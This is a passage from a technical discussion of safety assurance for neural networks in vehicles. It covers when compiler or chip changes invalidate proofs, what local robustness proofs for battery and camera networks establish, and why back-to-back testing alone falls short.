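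| Chip revision | Proofs about the integer network, if the arithmetic is unchanged | Everything listed for a compiler update, plus raw failure rates and the coverage of hardware protection |

After a compiler update, an engineer should first extract the weights, biases and scales from the new build and compare them with the old ones. An update can change these values without retraining, as ONNX Runtime's fix for bias overflow did. If the engineer can't read the values from the vendor's file format, they can't confirm that the direct proof still applies and should treat the update as a change of scales.

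A chip revision that requires a new engine also counts as a compiler change, even if the compiler version stays the same. In either case, if an integer output for a stored test frame changes, nobody should update the expected output until they know the cause.

Premise 1 can fail without any change to the software. Battery cells age, and a replacement camera may have different noise. ISO/PAS 8800 has separate subclauses on periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument and on re-training, re-validation and re-approval. Periodic re-evaluation matters most for changes like these, because there is no new build that would prompt someone to review the argument.

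### Do local proofs matter for vehicle safety?

A critic could accept all five premises and still doubt that the conclusion does much to show the vehicle is safe. Robustness proofs cover small changes around particular inputs, while accidents are more likely to involve something missing from the training data.

Published battery proofs give this objection some support. Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson (2023), in *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis*, analyzed a state-of-charge network at 100 consecutive time steps. The estimate had to stay within 5% of the true value despite sensor noise. They proved this at every step with noise of up to 10% in one measurement. With noise in all five measurements, they proved it at every step for 1% noise but at no step for 2.5%. Their method can overestimate the range of outputs, so the missing proofs at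 2.5% don't show that the network fails. The proofs cover only 100 moments in one test, and they apply only to the trained, real-valued network. To transfer them to an integer network, the engineer would have to repeat them with the 5% band narrowed by E on each side.

A proof for input noise of a few percent doesn't cover larger errors, such as a sensor stuck at the wrong value. When Skoglund and colleagues fixed single bits of the input measurements at 0 or 1, errors in the voltage disturbed the estimate most.

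For the camera detector, the critic is largely right about premise 2. At 20 meters per second and 30 frames per second, a stop sign appears in 120 frames over the last 80 meters, and the requirement allows six misses on average. Proving that the detector handles one of those frames adds little. Better training data or tests in fog would probably improve safety more than another hundred robustness proofs.

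The objection is much weaker against the other premises, because they don't depend on the property being local. If the compiled program matches the reference definition, test results for the reference, including precision and performance in haze, also apply to the vehicle. A compiler error can affect many consecutive frames, and every car with that build, in the same way, so allowing for a few missed frames gives little protection. For the small battery network, the property isn't local, since it covers every input that represents a resting cell above 4.1 volts.

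### Is back-to-back testing enough?

Back-to-back testing of a model and its generated code takes little effort, and commercial tools already support it. dSPACE's *Neural Net Coder*, a code generator scheduled for release in mid-November 2026, includes this testing, and dSPACE says the tool supports the workflow steps in ISO/PAS 8800. An engineer could reasonably ask whether further verification is necessary.

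For the small battery network, the test is enough to establish premise 3 if it covers every input on the release chip. Most back-to-back tests cover far less. In MathWorks' *Generate Code for Battery State of Charge Estimation Using Deep Learning*, the generated code must agree with the model to within 10^−7 on test data from four temperatures. The code runs on the developer's computer, so this test can't find errors in the vehicle's compiler or chip.

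Valot and colleagues ran some of their code on an embedded processor. Their aircraft-weight estimator could tolerate a deviation of up to 0.008. On 4,288 samples, the largest deviation was 0.0004 with 16-bit integers, which passed, and 0.02 with 12-bit integers, which failed. With 14-bit integers, this network passed but a second one failed, so a format that suits one network may not suit another. The test helps in choosing a format, but they leave a sound proof of the tolerance to future work and suggest that the test set may not be enough to check an implementation.

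A pass also shows only that the two versions agree. If the trained model underestimates the charge of a full battery, a faithful copy will make the same error and pass. Back-to-back testing therefore can't replace premise 2. MathWorks sells a separate function for checking robustness, which reports "verified", "violated" or "unproven" for a trained network.

Running a new estimator alongside the old one without letting it control anything provides more realistic inputs. *Onboard Battery Pack State of Charge Estimation Using a Trained Neural Network* (Jones, 2022) describes such a trial at the battery maker Gotion. The results were promising, with errors below 3% on test vehicles. But no feasible trial could demonstrate a failure rate as low as the 10 FIT target for hardware faults at ASIL D. That would take about 300 million hours without a failure, or 34,000 years of continuous driving by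 one car. ISO 26262 doesn't apply this target to software errors, and many mismatches would be harmless, so the comparison only gives a sense of scale.

Back-to-back testing is enough when the claim is statistical and the safety case can tolerate the error rate the test can't rule out. That may be true of a detector whose misses other sensors can catch. Back-to-back testing isn't enough for a claim about every input in a region, unless the test runs every one.
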